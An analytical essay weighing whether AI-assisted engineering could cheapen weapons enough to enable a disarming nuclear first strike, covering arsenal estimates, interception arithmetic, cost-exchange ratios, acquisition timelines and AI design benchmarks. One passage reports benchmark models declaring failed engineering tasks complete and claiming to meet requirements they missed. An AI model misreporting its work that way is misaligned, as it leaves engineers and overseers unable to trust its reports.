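# Whether AI could speed up weapons design and production enough to make a nuclear first strike possible

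## What a disarming first strike requires

A nuclear first strike is a nuclear attack that one state makes before its enemy has used nuclear weapons. In a disarming first strike, the attacker tries to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces so thoroughly that the enemy cannot retaliate. Strategists call an attack on those forces counterforce, as opposed to an attack on cities. A state has a secure second strike if it could absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Since the late 1950s, the large nuclear powers have deterred one another with this ability to retaliate, an arrangement called mutual assured destruction. Each side's leaders have had to assume that enough of the other side's weapons would survive any first strike to ruin their own country.

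In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that artificial intelligence could end this condition. In his account, a disarming strike has stayed out of reach because the required missiles, satellites, undersea drones and interceptors cost too much. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted engineering could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, and that a state with much better AI than its rival could build what it needed before the rival adapted.

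### The weapons to destroy

Most long-range nuclear missiles sit in silos, on mobile launchers or in submarines. A silo is a hardened underground shaft that holds one missile. The enemy knows where it is, but only a nearly direct hit will reliably destroy it. Bomber airfields and submarine ports are also fixed and much easier to destroy. With enough accurate weapons, an attacker could destroy many of these fixed targets. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a secret 1983 American study, which concluded that the new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, have destroyed all 1,398 Soviet silos.

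A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries and fires a nuclear missile. Russia and China have them, but the United States, Britain and France do not. In peacetime their crews mostly keep them in garrison, where they are as easy to find as a silo and far easier to destroy. In a crisis the crews drive them out and hide them, and an attacker then needs an accurate, recent position for each one.

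Ballistic missile submarines are the hardest of the three to destroy. They are not fast and are very vulnerable once found, so nearly all of their safety comes from staying hidden. They are also expensive to run, and most states keep only a fraction of them on patrol in peacetime and the rest in port. The number of hidden targets therefore depends heavily on the defending state's alert level, and it rises when an attack seems most likely.

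Nobody outside the governments concerned knows the exact size of these forces. The best public estimates come from a team at the Federation of American Scientists, who work from satellite images, official statements and old treaty declarations. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a table which the team has since brought up to 2026, give these figures for the three largest arsenals:

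| | Deployed warheads | Reserve or storage | Military stockpile | Retired, not yet dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 |
| China | about 34 | 586 | 620 | none |

Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at the bases of the aircraft that would carry them. The American figure includes about 100 bombs in Europe.

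Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 892 warheads deployed on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. Their list of missile types in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) shows roughly 126 missiles in silos and 198 on mobile launchers. The mobile missiles carry some 558 of the 892 land-based warheads. Of Russia's 13 ballistic missile submarines, two are usually in overhaul, and the other 11 carry about 64 warheads each.

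These numbers are uncertain and could change. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia had released no data under it since September 2022. Russia could also load stored warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that this could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent, though loading would take days at most for the bombers, months for the submarines and several years for the land-based missiles.

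*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China stores nearly all of its 620 warheads apart from their launchers. The accompanying table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) implies about 343 silos, 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, and six submarines with 12 single-warhead missiles each. Many of the silos may be empty. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports an American assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. An attacker who could not tell which silos were full would have to hit them all.

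The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues consider this possible, but American forecasts of China's arsenal have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still estimated the total in the low 200s.

An arsenal's readiness matters as much as its size. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Keeping forces on alert makes possible a policy of launch on warning, which means firing back on sensor evidence of an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. The policy appeals to states with many silos, because silos cannot be hidden and a government that expects to lose them has a motive to fire their missiles before they are destroyed. Russia keeps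 its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes, and its published 2024 doctrine lists reliable data on a missile attack as one ground for using nuclear weapons.

China also seems to be moving toward launch on warning. The US Defense Department believes Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. China has meanwhile reaffirmed its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning has its own danger, because warning systems have given false alarms before.

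### Six requirements

Pimpale sets out six things that an attacker would have to achieve together:

1. The attacker must suppress launch on warning, so that the victim does not fire its missiles while the attack is still on its way.
2. It must track every ballistic missile submarine at sea in real time and destroy them all within minutes.
3. It must find the mobile launchers that have left their garrisons, and know their positions well enough to strike them.
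4. It must destroy every silo, each of which takes almost a direct hit.
5. It must intercept the missiles that the victim still manages to launch.
6. Its leaders must overcome the nuclear taboo, the deep reluctance to use these weapons at all.

None of these requirements is physically impossible to meet, he maintains, and the prohibitive expense of meeting them at the necessary scale has protected deterrence. Expense is an odd explanation for the sixth, which is a moral and political inhibition. He reasons that missiles accurate to within a few metres could carry much smaller warheads with little or no fallout, and that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people, where a Cold War strike would have killed millions. Whether leaders would accept that many deaths depends only partly on cheaper hardware, because it also depends on the leaders themselves.

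The list also understates the task. It has no separate entry for bombers, presumably because in peacetime they stand at known airfields, and it covers an attack on only one country. In his longer essay, Pimpale sets a stricter test. The attacker must incapacitate the arsenals of all other states at once without suffering unacceptable damage. He thinks only the United States and China could plausibly try, and he treats Russia only as a potential target. But an attack on the United States might bring in Britain and France, which have about 400 deployed warheads between them, and an American attack on China would leave Russia's forces intact.

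Most of the requirements involve building hardware. Destroying silos would take many accurate missiles. To find hidden launchers and submarines, Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites, supplemented at sea by satellites that measure depth with pulses of light. Satellites would detect a submarine only intermittently, so undersea drones would have to follow it. Finally, the attacker would need interceptors to destroy missiles or warheads in flight. The United States has 44 interceptors today, while Pimpale's article calls for tens of thousands in orbit and his essay for about 100,000.

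Interceptors compensate for failures in every other part of a first strike. The better the attacker's defence, the more targets the strike can miss and still succeed. Simple arithmetic gives that number, and it is discouragingly small.

### Why nearly all is not enough

Let N be the number of warheads that the victim could launch if nobody interfered. Let p be the chance that the attack destroys a given warhead before launch, and q the chance that the attacker's defences stop one that gets away. (This q is per warhead; the defence may fire several interceptors at each.) The number of warheads that the attacker should expect to arrive is then

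N(1 − p)(1 − q).

If a strike destroyed 95 per cent (p = 0.95) of an arsenal of 600 warheads (N = 600), which is close to China's whole stockpile, 30 would be left. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of those (q = 0.9) would intercept 27, and three would arrive. Most of China's missile warheads have an estimated yield of 425 kilotons, nearly thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, so the attacker could still lose three cities.

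Three is an average. If the fate of each warhead were independent of the others, the chance that none arrived would be about 5 per cent. Pimpale notes that attackers may differ in how much damage they will tolerate, and that some might accept the loss of a city or two. On the same assumptions, the chance of two arrivals or fewer is about 42 per cent, so even that attacker would more likely than not lose more than it was willing to accept. For a 90 per cent chance that no warheads arrived, with p still at 0.95, the attacker would need defences that stopped about 99.65 per cent of the warheads they faced. If the defences stayed at 90 per cent, the strike could leave only about one of the 600 warheads intact.

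The number of warheads that get through rises in proportion to the size of the arsenal. At the same values of p and q, nine of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads would get through. The formula also shows why Pimpale lists launch on warning first. Russia's silo missiles carry roughly 334 deployed warheads. If Russia launched those missiles before the attack arrived, p for their warheads would be zero, and about 33 would get through a defence that stopped nine in ten.

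The right N for China is less clear. Only 34 or so Chinese warheads may be on missiles on an ordinary day, and the same formula applied to 34 gives 0.17 expected arrivals. China could not launch the other 586 in the first hour, but it could use some of them to retaliate days later if the attack missed some of the storage sites and some of the launchers. An attacker who counted only the loaded missiles would be assuming that it had found every storage site.

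A worse defect is that the formula treats each warhead's fate as independent, although warheads on the same submarine survive or are destroyed together. Suppose the attack destroys everything except one submarine with 48 warheads, the load of a British submarine before the government reduced it to 40. If q = 0.9, about five of the 48 arrive, and the chance that none arrives is 0.9^48, or about 0.6 per cent.

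For a Russian submarine with 64 warheads the expected number is between six and seven, and the chance of none is about 0.1 per cent. A Chinese submarine with its 12 single-warhead missiles would land one on average, with a 28 per cent chance of none. (Pimpale writes that a submarine can carry hundreds of warheads. Current estimates for Russian and Chinese boats are far lower, though as these figures show the lower loads are quite enough for Russia's purposes.)

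Batching can also help the attacker. Suppose the victim has a single submarine at sea, again with 48 warheads, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying it. On average, about a quarter of a warhead arrives, the same as if the 48 were scattered and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving. But the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of escaping unharmed when the warheads are all on one submarine, compared with 79 per cent when they are scattered. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the attacker loses about five cities at once. If the victim has five submarines at sea, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, the attacker has a 77 per cent chance of destroying all five.

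Those odds may not be independent either, because a flaw in the attacker's sensors, or a new habit among the victim's submarine crews, could hide every boat at once. Interceptors can also fail together. The figure of 0.6 per cent assumes that each interception is independent of the others. If a decoy that fooled one interceptor fooled all of them, a defence with an average success rate of 90 per cent might stop all 48 warheads nine times out of ten and none of them the tenth time.

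So an attacker would need high values of p and q, and good reason to believe that those values were right and that its systems would not all fail for the same reason. Trials against its own submarines and its own target missiles would give it some evidence, but it could not learn from them what the enemy would do differently in a real attack.

### The claim about AI

Pimpale's forecast depends on two questions. He asks whether AI can automate most of the intellectual labour in designing and building such hardware, and whether doing so would cut costs enough to change what militaries can afford and, in particular, the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel one unit of the other side's spending on weapons. He expects the answer to both to be yes. He argues that AI has improved at roughly the same rate in many fields, and the accounts of two launch companies suggest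 to him that much of the cost of aerospace hardware comes from desk work. But he grants that AI is much less mature in other kinds of engineering than in software, so his first answer depends on that trend continuing.

The longer essay adds that the attacker must field these systems at scale before the defender adapts. Pimpale guesses that fielding them at that scale would take two to five years once a state had a sufficient AI lead. He concedes in the same essay that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up a weapons programme, because the pace would then depend on how fast people could run experiments.

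Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a bolder claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes that line along with his suggestion that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He also imagined billions of tiny drones disabling the weapons that better sensors had found. Pimpale assumes much less. The AIs in his scenario are tireless programmers and designers, not necessarily superintelligent, and his forecast of falling costs does not depend on robots.

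The doubters include a broad school that Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to do much of the work people now do without giving any one state military technology that prevails over everyone else's. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025) respond to Aschenbrenner that he could be right, but that this is far from obvious. They argue that nuclear weapons and their missiles can run on 1950s technology, and that physics limits how far a usable signal from a submarine's engine noise can travel through churning water. They also expect that governments that saw such a threat coming would harden their arsenals further.

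## The argument that cheaper engineering could overturn deterrence

A state that fears a disarming strike can answer each new interceptor by building another missile. Whether that works depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which here means the attacker's cost of countering one more of the victim's missiles, divided by that missile's price. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The ratio is then 10, and the victim can keep adding missiles until the attacker gives up. If the ratio were below one, the attacker could afford to counter every missile.

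The idea comes from Cold War arguments about missile defence, where "the defender" meant the side with the interceptors. In a first strike, the attacker has the interceptors, so a high ratio protects the victim.

### Nitze's test

American officials made the ratio into a formal test in the 1980s. President Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), a research programme on defences against Soviet missiles, and his arms control adviser Paul Nitze wanted a rule for deciding whether to build what it produced. He set out three conditions in a speech to the World Affairs Council in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 (State Department, *Editorial Note*). A defence had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin". Nitze explained that the third condition meant adding defence had to be so cheap that the other side would have no incentive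 to add offence (quoted in Costlow 2022, *A Curious Criterion*).

Nitze feared that a defence that failed his criteria would fuel the arms race by pushing the Soviet Union to build more missiles and countermeasures. Soviet officials were already arguing that they would have to build up their intercontinental missiles if SDI went ahead, according to a note that Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, dictated a week after the speech. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, Nitze and Secretary of State George Shultz needed the criteria to secure deep cuts in nuclear forces. Critics suspected Nitze of planning to trade SDI away. He later wrote that American technology at the time could not have met his criteria, though he thought an unexpected breakthrough was possible.

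Estimates of the ratio differed. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, a paper from the same period, cites a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost 1 or 2 per cent as much as SDI, which implies a ratio of 50 or 100. The paper disputes this claim and argues that costs change, so a poor ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose SDI. Pimpale makes a similar argument about AI. He accepts that the ratio has favoured the victim until now, but argues that AI might change it.

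### The argument in steps

Pimpale does not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. Physics does not rule out the hardware for a disarming strike. Its cost has kept it out of reach.
2. Most of that cost is intellectual labour, such as design, analysis, software, testing and paperwork.
3. By the mid-2030s, AI will be able to do most of this labour.
4. A state with a large AI lead will get the saving, and its rival will not.
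5. The leader will therefore pay less to cancel a missile than its rival pays to build one, so the rival cannot restore its deterrent by building more.

The claim about physics fits interceptors better than sensors. In the longer essay, Pimpale writes that the historical bottleneck in missile defence was "cost and production volume, not physics". He is more careful about submarine detection, where he lists several hard physical limits. A submarine's magnetic signature fades with the cube of distance, clouds and sea ice block laser pulses, and background noise in the ocean limits how faint a sound passive sonar can detect. Cheaper engineering would not remove these limits, although it might lead to ways around some of them.

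The claim about AI's abilities depends on evidence about engineering outside software. Even an AI that could do all the desk work would make weapons ten times cheaper only if desk work made up at least nine tenths of their cost. The figures Pimpale gives do not show that desk work makes up that much.

### Where two rocket companies spend their money

Pimpale's figures come from Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American companies that launch small rockets and build spacecraft. Research and development (R&D), which he regards as mostly engineers' work, took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending. Sales, general and administrative costs, which include finance, contracts and legal work, took 21 to 22 per cent. The other 31 to 51 per cent was cost of revenues, the cost of making and launching what the companies sold. He describes this category as a mixture of technicians' and engineers' labour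 and bought materials and parts.

The published results of Rocket Lab (2026) and Firefly Aerospace (2026) support his claim. One end of each range matches Rocket Lab's accounts for 2024, and the other matches Firefly's for 2025. The last two columns of the table below follow from the rounded shares.

| | R&D | Sales and administration | Cost of revenues | Cut in total cost if the first two were free | Fall in cost of revenues still needed for a tenfold cut |
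|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Lab, 2024 | 28% | 21% | 51% | 2.0 times | 80% |
| Rocket Lab, 2025 | 33% | 20% | 48% | 2.1 times | 79% |
| Firefly, 2025 | 48% | 22% | 31% | 3.2 times | 68% |

So if AI did all the R&D and administration for nothing, these companies' costs would fall by a factor of between two and just over three. For a tenfold reduction, they would also have to cut the cost of making and launching things by 68 to 80 per cent. This follows from Amdahl's law, which Pimpale mentions when he discusses the speed of research, and under which improving one part of a process cannot save more than that part's share of the whole.

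Even a factor of two or three may be too generous, because much R&D spending does not go on staff. According to a note in its accounts, Firefly Aerospace spent $291 million on R&D and administration in 2025, including $122 million (42 per cent) on staff pay and $77 million on materials and consumables. If Firefly had paid none of those staff and nothing else had changed, its total costs would have fallen from $421 million to $299 million, a factor of 1.4. The real saving could be larger, because some contractor fees and office costs would also go, and better simulation might reduce the hardware used up in tests. Still, Pimpale's description of R&D as mostly cognitive labour looks too strong for a company that builds and tests rockets.

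The shares also vary a good deal from year to year. Rocket Lab spent 34 cents on R&D for every dollar of cost of revenues in 2022 and 69 cents in 2025, according to figures on edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings. The company was developing Neutron, a larger rocket that it hoped to launch for the first time in late 2026. Much of a young rocket company's R&D pays for rockets it has not yet sold, so its R&D share is a poor guide to the cost of building another of the rockets it already makes. A state that wanted tens of thousands of interceptors would care mainly about the cost of building each additional one.

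### Engineering inside the parts

Pimpale replies that the price of the parts a company buys also includes desk work. His example is the star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation. One can cost more than $100,000, although the camera sensor, housing and processor inside may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for R&D and for qualification, the tests and paperwork that show a part works reliably under the conditions of use. If AI made that work cheap, the supplier could lower its price, which would reduce the buyer's cost of revenues.

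It is possible to work out how far this reply could go. Suppose that every supplier, and every supplier's supplier, had the same cost shares as the launch company, and that AI made R&D and administration free at all of them. Only hands-on labour and raw materials would still cost anything. Let c be the share of total cost that goes on cost of revenues, and let h be the part of the cost of revenues that goes on labour and materials of this sort, with the rest going on bought parts. The fraction of the original cost that remains is

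ch / (1 − c(1 − h)).

If h were 50 per cent, costs would fall by a factor of 2.9 with Rocket Lab's 2024 shares and 5.5 with Firefly's. Costs would fall tenfold only if h were no more than about 11 per cent with Rocket Lab's shares, or 25 per cent with Firefly's. Firefly's note gives its cost of sales as a single line, so outsiders have to guess h. But h has to cover welding, assembly, launch crews and raw metal, and 11 per cent seems very low for all that.

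The star tracker has another weakness as an example. Pimpale himself attributes its high price to low volume: manufacturers sell so few that each one must carry a large share of the R&D. The cost of one unit is roughly

F/n + v,

where F is the fixed cost of design and qualification, n is the number built, and v is the cost of making one more. To put invented but plausible numbers on it, let v be $5,000 and F $9.5 million. If the manufacturer builds 100 star trackers, each costs $100,000, and free engineering would cut that to $5,000, a saving of 95 per cent. If it builds 100,000, each already costs only $5,095, and free engineering would save less than 2 per cent.

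AI would therefore save the most per unit on equipment that a state builds by the dozen. Pimpale's first strike depends on equipment built by the hundred thousand, on which AI would save the least. Most of the fall in that equipment's price would come from producing it in volume, which any state with the factories and the money could do, whether or not it leads in AI. AI would matter more if the attacker had to redesign its interceptors every year or two to cope with new decoys, because it would then build fewer of each design. AI would also matter for the first few units of something entirely new.

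These calculations assume that AI would do the same engineering that people do now, but at no cost. A state with very cheap engineers would presumably do far more engineering, and could use it to reduce the labour and materials the product needs, which would lower v as well.

Human engineers have already achieved a large fall in physical costs. Pimpale compares two medium-lift rockets, Orbital's Antares at about $12,900 per kilogram to low orbit and SpaceX's Falcon 9 at $2,864. (He calls the gap sixfold, but by his figures it is about four and a half times.) Company accounts cannot show whether AI would bring another such fall.

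Pimpale names production as his central technical uncertainty, because much manufacturing knowledge is never written down, which leaves an AI little to learn from. He also expects AI to do little to reduce the cost of the silo that houses a ground-based interceptor, because most of the roughly $21 million goes to manual labour and materials.

### What an exposure score measures

Pimpale also cites a 2021 article in which the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his co-authors gave aerospace manufacturing an AI exposure score of 0.519. That is in the 70th percentile of industries, about level with real estate. The score estimates how far the abilities used in an industry's jobs overlap with what AI can do. It only compares industries with one another, so 0.519 does not mean that AI could do 52 per cent of the work.

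The score also does not mean that costs would fall by 52 per cent, because it concerns only workers, and an aerospace company also pays for metal, propellant, machine tools and test stands. An overlap between the abilities of AI and those of an engineer does not show whether AI would replace the engineer or only help, and an engineer who works twice as fast may still spend months waiting for a test result. In Pimpale's own comparison, estate agents may be as exposed to AI as aerospace workers are, but most of the price of a house is land and construction, so that exposure does not imply that houses will soon cost a tenth as much.

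### A tenfold cut is not enough in his own example

Pimpale's example of cheaper engineering assumes a larger cut in the attacker's costs than the tenfold cut he forecasts in his article. In the example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the enemy's missile still costs $1 million. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In his longer essay, Pimpale does write of cutting unit costs by "orders of magnitude".

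The example also keeps the missile's price fixed. If the victim's weaker AI cut that price to a third while the attacker's costs fell to a tenth, the ratio would shift in the attacker's favor by a factor of only 3.3.

A larger difficulty is that one interceptor does not cancel one missile. Many missiles carry several warheads, which separate in flight, and after that the attacker must stop each one. Interceptors also miss. Pimpale puts the chance that a present American interceptor hits its target at 55 per cent. If each shot is independent, three shots at a warhead stop it 91 per cent of the time. The ratio then becomes

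wsI / M,

where w is the number of warheads on the missile, s the number of shots at each, I the price of an interceptor and M the price of the missile. With three shots per warhead and a $1 million missile, it takes these values:

| Price of one interceptor | One warhead per missile | Four warheads | Eight warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 30 | 120 | 240 |
| $1 million (tenfold cut) | 3 | 12 | 24 |
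| $100,000 (hundredfold cut) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Against missiles with four warheads, even the hundredfold cut leaves the attacker paying slightly more than the victim.

Several things would lower these numbers. An interceptor that hit the missile while its engines were still burning would destroy all the warheads at once, but an attacker relying on orbiting interceptors would need a great many, since most would be out of reach of any given launch. One rocket could carry several kill vehicles, the small craft that collide with warheads. Better software might raise the 55 per cent. The $1 million price for a nuclear missile is only illustrative, and the missile also needs warheads and a silo, launcher or submarine.

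### The ratio in a first strike

The attacker in a first strike has a further advantage that Nitze's test leaves out. Its interceptors face only the missiles that the strike has failed to destroy. If p is again the chance that the strike destroys a given warhead before launch, the attacker's average cost of cancelling one more missile is

A + (1 − p)wsI,

where A is the cost of finding and attacking that missile before launch. Take p = 0.95, four warheads, three shots at each and a $1 million missile. With interceptors at $10 million, the second term is $6 million, six times the price of the missile. With interceptors at $1 million it is $600,000. A tenfold cut could then take the ratio below one, provided that A came to less than $400,000. This is a better case for Pimpale's conclusion than the one he makes with his own example.

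It has two weak points. First, the victim decides what to build next, and would sensibly build whatever the attacker finds hardest to destroy. If a new missile on a hidden submarine had an even chance of surviving (p = 0.5), the second term would be $6 million again, even with the cheaper interceptors. Second, the formula gives an average, and an attacker that could not accept losing a city would have to buy enough interceptors for the submarine it missed. For a Russian submarine with 64 warheads, three shots at each warhead would take 192 interceptors, all of them within range. The attacker's ability to find submarines may therefore affect the ratio as much as the price of its interceptors.

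Some analysts think the ratio gets too much attention. Costlow, a former Pentagon official, objects that Nitze's test assumes an adversary knows the ratio, wants to build enough missiles to beat the defence, and can afford to. He points out that the United States buys plenty of equipment that would fail the test. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it would surely cost far less. Costlow is writing about defending American cities, but his point about money also applies to a first strike. A rich attacker could disarm a poor rival even at a ratio of three if the rival ran out of money first, and a ratio of one half would not help an attacker whose rival was willing to spend more than twice as much.

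The ratio also leaves out time. An attacker that fielded its weapons within Pimpale's two to five years could succeed even at a poor ratio, because the victim's extra silos and submarines would not be ready. If fielding the weapons took 15 years, the victim would have time to build them, and the ratio would matter a great deal.

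## How far AI can shorten design and testing

Major American weapons programmes take more than 12 years on average to go from start to first usable weapon, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. AI would have to cut that time by more than half to reach even the upper end of Pimpale's estimate of two to five years, and mass production would have to fit within those years too.

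The 43 major programmes that have delivered took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 are expected to take an average of 149 months. GAO thinks the average will rise further. The average leaves out six programmes that have no current delivery date, and eight others postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without moving the delivery dates that depend on them.

GAO's figures run only to initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. At that point, an attacker that wanted tens of thousands of interceptors would still have to build nearly all of them.

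### Desk work and physical work

Almost every step of a weapons programme mixes thinking with physical work:

| Step | Work at a desk | Physical work and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Deciding what the weapon must do, estimating costs, getting the money | Very little |
| New technology | Choosing an approach, analysing results | Building and trying new components |
| Design | Drawings, simulations, software, circuit layouts | Wind tunnel and bench tests |
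| Prototype | Planning the build, ordering parts | Making tools, waiting for parts, assembly |
| Testing and qualification | Planning tests, analysing data, writing reports | Firing engines, shaking and heating parts, flights |
| First units | Manuals and training plans | Starting production, delivery, training crews |

AI could in principle take over most of the desk work. It can affect the physical work only indirectly, for example by choosing better tests, unless it also controls machines.

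GAO lists immature technology, software deficiencies and poor test results among the causes of delay. Software looks like the easiest of these for AI to fix, but faster programming would have helped OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, only if its programmers had been told which problems were unresolved. The Pentagon spent 13 years and more than $7 billion developing OCX before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the programme was not taking in feedback from its users, and that a list of unresolved problems was growing as a result.

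Other delays begin with decisions about what to build. GAO criticises the Pentagon for fixing a weapon's requirements years in advance and then measuring progress against them, even as threats and technology change. The Navy cut its new frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of unstable design. The Army did not identify the critical technologies in its XM30 combat vehicle until seven years after the programme started, and then found that several were immature. The habit is long-standing, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes billions of dollars wasted since 1990 on programmes that often delivered nothing usable. AI could give officials better advice on these decisions, but it would help only if they followed it.

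The Pentagon has tried to speed up weapons development without AI, through a rapid route called the "middle tier of acquisition" for programmes that should finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on this route started with immature technologies, according to GAO. GAO treats a technology as mature at level 7 of the nine-level technology readiness scale, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of the 18 started with technologies at level 3 or 4. Eight of the 18 are still on the route, and seven of those still have immature technologies.

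The F-15EX fighter did much better. It entered the rapid route with its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. The F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so its engineers had far less to invent. GAO credits mature technology and does not mention AI.

This makes quick programmes hard to interpret. If a company takes a new missile from contract to flight in 18 months and credits AI, the speed may also have come from a simpler design or from using an existing motor and seeker. A fair test would compare it with an equally simple missile designed without AI. Most of the hardware on Pimpale's list, such as interceptors in orbit and drones that can follow a submarine for weeks, is at the other extreme from the F-15EX.

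### What AI can do at the desk

AI is strongest in software. Pimpale cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that the best models of 2026 succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. By May 2026, the best models could do such long tasks with a 50 per cent success rate that METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A missile's guidance software is harder to check than most of these tasks, because it has to work with a particular set of sensors, motors and fins.

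Pimpale describes automated hardware design as more speculative. Current models are poor at interpreting images and often make mistakes in physical reasoning. He attributes this to a shortage of training data, since people seldom write down how everyday objects behave. He expects AI companies to commission this data once it becomes valuable enough.

The broadest recent test of these skills, *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), supports his caution about the present. It tested seven leading models in 26 professional engineering programs, on tasks that included drawing parts, simulating stresses, laying out circuit boards and planning how a machine tool should cut a part. Software then checked the finished files for correct dimensions and physical feasibility, so work that only looked correct scored nothing.

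On a sample of 306 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6. All seven models scored zero on 129 of the tasks. In mechanical drawing, the two leaders scored 45.1 and 42.6, and no other model scored above 26.2. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol came second to Claude Opus 5, with 33.5. Results in electronics were mixed. Claude Opus 5 led there too, and circuit-board layout was one of the few kinds of optimisation task on which models often earned partial credit. Models did worst at planning for machine tools, where none scored above 12.5.

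The models had the most trouble carrying a design from one program to another. They succeeded in 6 of 168 attempts at such tasks. In one failed run, a drawing lost its scale when the second program imported it. In another, a table of circuit-board measurements had the wrong column heading, so the next program could not use it.

Some of this difficulty comes from how people have divided up the work. When Gao and colleagues let the models choose their own software and order of steps on four of these problems, the models succeeded in 13 of 28 attempts. They had failed all 28 with the prescribed programs. An arms company that rebuilt its design process around AI might see a similar gain.

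The best models often did not notice their mistakes, which is a more worrying result for weapons work. Claude Opus 5 declared the task complete in 74 per cent of its failed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 87 per cent. One model gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the circuit board, then reported at the end that it had met every requirement. As long as this happens, engineers have to spend time checking the work.

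Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not included in *EngiWorld*, has the highest score, 61 per cent, on a smaller test called *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026). It scored about 85 per cent on the tasks that asked models to rebuild a part from an engineering drawing. These scores include partial credit, so they are not the percentage of parts the model got completely right. Chen, Xia and Mao work for gNucleus AI, which develops AI for this kind of design, but they have released their tasks and results for others to check.

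Static parts are also easier for AI to design than machines. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tests AI agents on designing mechanisms whose parts must engage, slide and lock, in 46 families from simple assemblies to coupled transmissions. Agents produced mechanisms in every family, but this is stronger evidence of the range of mechanisms they can design than of how reliably they can design them.

AI has produced clearer gains in improving existing designs. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent redesigned a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. It could adjust about 1,650 values in the computer model but run only 15 simulations. It reduced the simulated strain by a third, for $19 of AI use. From the same starting point, Tosca, an industrial optimisation program, reduced the strain by about a tenth and then stopped improving. On an example that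 comes with Tosca, agents beat it in 9 of 12 runs. Their advantage was smaller on a simpler shape with fewer values to adjust than simulations to run, where a good conventional optimiser caught up. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), which covers optimisation problems from five fields of engineering, also found that AI is getting better at improving designs step by step but still has large difficulties.

The example closest to a missile is a small rocket engine. *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carried out the preliminary design of a thrust chamber, the part in which propellants burn and push out hot gas. Engines of this class produce about a hundred newtons of thrust, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram object. The agent first looked for a layout of cooling channels that would keep the walls from overheating, and found none. An engineer then approved a change in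 the engine's operating conditions. The agent worked out which earlier results the change had made obsolete, found workable designs for the parts, generated the shape, and coordinated simulations of the injector, the combustion and the structure.

This kind of coordination takes engineers a lot of time, because changing the propellant mixture alters the heat, which alters the cooling and then the shape. He and his colleagues also showed in three controlled trials that their system blocked calculations based on outdated inputs. But engineers still approved the important changes, and the whole case took place in simulation. *TurboAgent* (2026), on AI agents for designing turbines and compressors, cites another study in which specially trained language models outperformed human experts at rocket design tasks. Neither result shows how long it would take to design and build a working engine from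 scratch, and a build-up for a first strike would depend on that time.

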